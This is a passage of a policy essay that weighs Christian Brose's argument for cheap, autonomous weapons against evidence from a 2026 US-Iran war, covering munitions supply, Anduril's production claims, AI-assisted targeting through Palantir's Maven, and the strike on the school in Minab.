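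Brose gave neither a number of missiles nor a yearly production rate, and the claim depends heavily on the rate. It would mean 400 to 500 launches at 50 missiles a year, but 800 to 1,000 at 100 a year. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports the general point, saying that operations in 2026 exposed how shallow American munitions stocks are. This is good evidence of a shortage from a body that does not sell missiles, but it does not confirm Brose's figure, which is best treated as an estimate by an executive whose company makes a cheaper alternative.

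Iran's drones created the reverse problem for the United States, which had to shoot them down. Common prewar estimates put the cost of a Shahed, Iran's best-known attack drone, at $20,000 to $50,000, and that of a PAC-3, an interceptor for the Patriot air-defence system, at about $4 million. On those rough figures, one interceptor costs as much as 80 to 200 drones. *The Arsenal of Democracy* (Freymann and Halem, 2025) calls this kind of exchange unsustainable.

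The cost ratio overstates the defender's disadvantage. Guns, jammers and smaller missiles can stop many drones for much less, and a $4 million interceptor is worth firing if it saves a $100 million radar. The supply of interceptors is a harder limit than their cost. A hundred drones would cost Iran $5 million at most, but stopping each with one PAC-3 would use up a hundred interceptors that take a long time to replace. Freymann and Halem estimate that Ukraine alone uses interceptors about ten times faster than American manufacturers can make them.

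Brose said in June that Iran was "still in the fight" because of low-cost drones and similar weapons, despite enormous damage to its government, military and industry. That is plausible and supports his view that cheap weapons help a side absorb losses. But Iran's drones mostly show that the United States needs cheap interceptors. The cheap force in his essay is mainly meant to find and attack targets, and thousands of attack drones would not by themselves protect an American base from Iran's Shahed drones.

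In the same remarks, Brose said that the government should keep buying exquisite weapons. He objects to having nothing else, because a force with only Tomahawks will fire Tomahawks at everything. The cost-per-target example supports this more modest position, since the expensive missile may be justified against a distant, well-defended bunker but rarely against a lorry in the open.

### Who can build them

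Freymann and Halem think the United States still has better technology than China in most areas but cannot produce enough of it. One reason is that only a handful of companies make rocket motors, and suppliers will not expand without long-term orders. Designing another cheap missile does not help much if it needs the same scarce motors.

Freymann and Halem also doubt that drones will replace older weapons. In the late nineteenth century, many strategists expected the cheap torpedo to make the battleship obsolete. Large navies responded by developing the torpedo boat destroyer to protect their battleships, and using the two together remained standard for fifty years. Freymann and Halem expect drones to join existing forces in a similar way, and they warn that programmes like Replicator could become "expensive science projects" without a clearer place in war plans. The precedent also gives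 Brose some support, since navies had to buy many new ships to keep the old ones useful.

Brose would solve the production problem by designing weapons that are easy to make. He told the Washington audience that workers with little training and simple tools can assemble Anduril's weapons, and he pointed to the company's new 5-million-square-foot factory in Ohio. He thinks this approach could raise output tenfold or twentyfold. The approach is sensible for a long war, but so far the increase is a forecast from the company that sells the weapons.

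Anduril's attempt to make rocket motors shows how hard this can be. In late June 2026, one exploded during a test at its factory in McHenry, Mississippi. Popa (2026), in *Anduril rocket motor explodes at Mississippi test site*, reports that nobody was hurt and that most of the damage was to the test stand. The company's chief operating officer, Matt Grimm, called such failures a routine source of data, which is fair, and Brose has long argued that the Pentagon should tolerate more of them. Insiders also said the programme was already behind schedule, which is more serious because Anduril presents itself as faster than the older contractors and rocket motors are among the parts in shortest supply.

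Anduril also has a large stake in how the Pentagon answers these questions. The Pentagon bought the company's Altius-600 and Ghost-X drones through Replicator. Hicks and Sherman recount that when unnamed industry executives criticised Replicator in Politico in December 2023, Brose told them on LinkedIn, in cruder words, to help or keep quiet. Anduril's co-founder Palmer Luckey is also helping the Pentagon choose technologies that the company hopes to sell. Since September 2026, he has co-directed Project Meridian, a Pentagon study of the technologies that American forces will need, with Elon Musk and the former Republican politician Newt Gingrich.

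This doesn't refute the arithmetic of cheap weapons, but it means buyers need independent figures for what the weapons cost on delivery, how often they hit under enemy jamming, and how many a factory can make in a month. Brose's proposed contests, with real weapons and fixed prices, could provide some of those figures if the government ran the tests and published the results.

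## AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 Iran war and the place of human judgement

Brose's network would give software much of the work that officers and analysts do now, so he has to explain which tasks people should keep. In his Foreign Affairs article, which Al Majalla reprinted, he wants machines to be autonomous "to the extent that is ethically acceptable", and he thinks that extent is large.

Brose mainly argues that machines are better than people at processing raw sensor data and assigning tasks to vehicles and weapons, and that handing over this work could give people more time for moral decisions about what a war should achieve. According to Hammes's summary of the book, an autonomous weapon only has to make better decisions than people do under the stress of combat, not perfect ones. Brose's example is a scared 19-year-old, who may be worse than a machine at telling a tank from another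 vehicle.

Brose expects existing law to settle many hard cases. He suggests that the legal concept of "areas of active hostilities", which lowers the threshold for using violence within a limited territory, could help with the dilemmas of lethal autonomous weapons. He thinks the greater danger is that Americans will trust machines too little and move too slowly while China and Russia go ahead with fewer scruples.

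"Human command, machine control" shows how these claims would apply in practice. A commander might, for example, order a group of drones to destroy missile launchers inside a marked area before dawn and forbid them to fire near a hospital. The drones would divide up the area, search it and attack without further approval. Brose says the real challenge is giving machines human intent. He does not consider this a new problem, because officers already delegate to soldiers they have tested.

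However, soldiers and software fail differently. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that small changes in input can substantially change a statistical AI system's output. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) also reports his warning that it can be hard to reconstruct how a complex system reached a recommendation. A lieutenant who does well in one exercise will probably cope with a slightly different one, and can explain afterwards what went wrong. A good test result gives less assurance that a machine will do either.

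### What Maven does

The Maven Smart System, the software at the centre of the Iran war, is a decision support system built by the data company Palantir. It gives people intelligence and planning information but does not fire weapons, so it does not fit Brose's formula neatly. According to Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), Maven's algorithms pick out potential targets from satellite images and other intelligence. Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, runs inside Maven and helps planners sort the information and set priorities.

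The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), by the Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, describes AI systems combining hundreds of intelligence sources. Brose's company, Anduril, also had a part in the war. Brennan writes that its Lattice system merged sensor data to help commanders follow events and to support autonomous operations.

Within the six-step kill chain, Maven mainly finds and fixes targets, then recommends which to hit. People decide whether to strike, and crews launch the weapons. Public accounts are vague about the approval, including how many people review each target and what they see before they agree.

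Maven therefore works before the command, whereas the drones in the example work after it. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, thinks this is new. Someone who fires a self-guiding missile has already chosen its target, but targeting software produces its own judgement before the person decides, faster than anyone can question it. A commander who accepts nearly every recommendation is still formally in command, but the software has made most of the choices.

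A 2023 Pentagon directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let people exercise an appropriate level of judgement over the use of force. Witnesses at the September hearing doubted that a person's approval is enough. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," said Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance. She argued that the person pressing it often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system.

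### How much faster

Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said in March that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. People involved in an internal Pentagon review told Bloomberg that work on lists of proposed targets, which took hours in earlier conflicts, now took minutes, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

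These are statements by insiders, not measurements. The insiders do not say how long the lists were or how many staff were involved, and they compare speed but not mistakes. A fair test would give the same intelligence to two teams, one with Maven and one without, and measure how long each took and what share of its chosen targets were wrong.

The pace of the strikes is better documented. US forces reportedly hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. The Washington Institute puts the total at more than 13,000 within 38 days, while O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that it reached 13,000 within a month. The Washington Institute's figure averages about 340 a day, roughly a third of the first day's rate.

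Even these figures do not isolate the effect of the software, because the number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are within range and how much officers planned before the war. The United States and Israel chose the date of the attack, so their planners could have prepared much of the first day's target list in advance.

### The school at Minab

On that first day, 28 February, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, according to an Associated Press investigation cited in *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (Keaten, 2026). A UN Human Rights Council fact-finding mission says that two cruise missiles struck the school and killed 157 people, 123 of them children. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, and in March *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) put the toll at 175 or more.

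The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). The images also showed separate entrances, a playground and sports markings.

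The UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, though this standard is lower than proof in court. It reached a similar conclusion about a strike the same day on a sports complex and homes in Lamerd. Central Command denies responsibility for the Lamerd strike.

Most of what is publicly known about AI's part comes from Bloomberg's sources. They said that military records still listed the school as an IRGC facility, and that Maven included it in its recommended sites for the first day. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) recounts that some intelligence analysts had noticed changes at the site, but the main targeting database never reflected them. The sources also said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess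 the site. Bloomberg linked the specialists' absence to staff cuts and decisions about their role.

Nobody outside the inquiry can yet tell whether AI changed the outcome. A team working from paper files might also have trusted the old label. It is unclear whether Maven's algorithms examined recent images of the school or only passed the label on, who approved the strike, and how long they spent on it. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but this was his own assessment. Turse reported in March that the Pentagon had traced the strike to a "targeting error", but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

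If Bloomberg's sources are right, Maven quickly put an existing mistake on a strike list, and the people who saw the list were too ready to believe it. The speed also had little military value here, because the building had stood in the same place for at least a decade, unlike the launcher in the earlier example, which drives off after 20 minutes. Planners may have good reason to hit many fixed sites at once, before the enemy can react, but that does not justify rushing the checks, especially for the side that decides when the war begins.

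### Where the saved time went

Brose's claim about attention is a prediction about how an organisation will use the hours it saves. It can use them for checking or for finding more targets, or it can do the same work with fewer people.

Checking the targets would have been feasible. If one analyst needs 30 minutes to compare a proposed target with recent images, a thousand targets would take 500 hours, or about 42 analysts working one 12-hour shift each. Brose says that tens of thousands of people already handle sensor data, so the US military should be able to find 42 analysts for this work.

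The known facts about Minab suggest that the military chose otherwise. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators get an "exceedingly small" window to review each target. He gave no figure, and it can't be calculated from the strike rate without knowing how many officers shared the work. A single officer approving the first thousand targets would have had 86 seconds for each, while 20 officers would have had almost half an hour.

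Larry Lewis, who founded CNA's centre for autonomy and AI and has advised the Pentagon on civilian harm, thinks the debate over whether humans or machines should decide misses the larger risk. In his experience, civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and AI that merely copies existing tasks can speed up such errors. He cares most about whether anyone checks the results afterwards, an assessment step missing from Brose's three-part chain. Without it, a military cannot tell whether its new tools make mistakes more or less common.

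Brose's standard of better-than-human judgement is reasonable but incomplete, because it covers only the rate of mistakes, and faster targeting also changes the number of decisions. People make grave mistakes without AI. In 1988, the overwhelmed crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and a machine that identified aircraft more reliably could have saved them. But a system that makes half as many mistakes per target and selects ten times as many targets causes five times as many wrong strikes. That could still be the better choice if the extra strikes shortened the war enough, so the ethical judgement depends on their military effect.

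The scared 19-year-old is also a poor model for Minab. He has to recognise something in front of him within seconds, whereas the analysts had to find out that a building's use had changed, and some already had. The concept of active hostilities helps even less, because it identifies areas where force is easier to justify but does not change the status of a school inside them.

The best defence of speed comes from another use of AI in the same war, warning aircrews of threats. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, said that AI had cut the time needed to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. An aircraft flying at 480 knots covers 160 nautical miles in 20 minutes, so it could be well inside an air-defence battery's range before the warning arrived. If the warning is false, the crew has usually lost only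 some fuel and time. Conley's numbers are another commander's estimate, but even a much smaller gain would be useful. The same reasoning supports a quick attack on a launcher that is about to fire, although a mistaken attack can kill the wrong people.

Software could also speed up the checking. A program that compared every label in a targeting database with recent images might have flagged the playground at Minab long before the war. Lewis says militaries don't get features that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

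Summers wants allied governments to redesign oversight along these lines and to agree now on which judgements must stay human. He draws on British practice, in which a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike a target and a policy adviser considers whether they should. A lawful strike can still split a coalition or turn local people against the forces that need their help. Weighing such consequences is close to the moral work that Brose wants to free people to do, but they will only do it if someone assigns it to them and gives them enough time.

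### Running out of targets

The campaign was a success when measured by what it destroyed. The first day's strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and Cooper said US forces achieved their military objectives in less than 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to threaten the region.

The political results were much worse. In June, Turse (2026) wrote in *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives* that President Trump had achieved none of his stated goals. A few days later, in *Trump Celebrates Achieving Absolutely Nothing in Iran*, Turse (2026) described terms for ending the war that restored the prewar situation, with the Strait of Hormuz open and no nuclear deal. Turse is a hostile critic, but later events also went badly for the administration. In July, according to Axios, Cooper told the White House and the Pentagon that US forces had mostly exhausted their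 list of targets. By late November Iran, now led by Khamenei's son, was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers using the strait, which was effectively blockaded.

In his review for the Modern War Institute, Lynch had warned against confusing destroyed targets with political success, quoting the strategist Colin Gray's remark that "the enemy is not just a target set". Feldstein thinks leaders made this mistake in the Iran war by confusing the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, blames an older habit of relying on strategic air power, which he argues failed again even with the help of AI.

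The July report shows why more speed would probably not have helped. At the first day's rate, US forces would have hit 13,000 targets in 13 days instead of 38, but the same government in Tehran would still have had to decide whether to give in.

The war is strong evidence against the claim that the side with the faster kill chain wins. The United States had about as large an advantage in finding and striking targets as it is ever likely to have, and after nine months it had not won. Cheap weapons helped Iran keep fighting, as Brose says, but if that explains the result, then speed was not enough to win.

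The war is a weaker test of Brose's narrower aim of denying China control of the western Pacific. Trump needed Iran's leaders to change their behaviour, and bombing could only put pressure on them. A force defending Taiwan would get closer to its goal with each ship of the invasion fleet it sank. Speed should matter more there because ships move and shoot back. China, unlike Iran, would also have its own fast battle network. But Iran kept most tankers out of the narrow Strait of Hormuz against an opponent with far better sensors and software, which complicates even this version of the argument.

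### When both sides are fast

If both sides had fast, automated forces, a clash might grow into a larger war before leaders could stop it. Iran's ambassador to the UN, Gholamhossein Darzi, told the Security Council in November that new military technology increases the risks of escalation and miscalculation, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. For example, a drone might mistake a patrol boat for an attacker and fire. If each side's software took 30 seconds to detect and answer an attack, the two forces could exchange 20 attacks in ten minutes, while officials were still trying to reach their leaders.

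The Iran war is not a test of this fear, because Trump ordered the first attack deliberately, only one side is known to have had a system like Maven, and the leaders had months in which to stop.

"Human command, machine control" offers a partial answer, because commanders can set limits in advance. Summers notes that automated air defences already complete engagements without human intervention, but only within a narrow range of conditions that people set beforehand. Governments could let such defences act at full speed but require a person's decision before any strike on a new country or a new kind of target. Jamming is a weakness here too, because a machine that keeps fighting after it loses contact may never receive an order to stop.

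The limits would also be hardest to keep in the war Brose has in mind. Destroying a missile launcher on the Chinese mainland might be the quickest way to save an American ship, but it might also turn a fight at sea into a much larger war.
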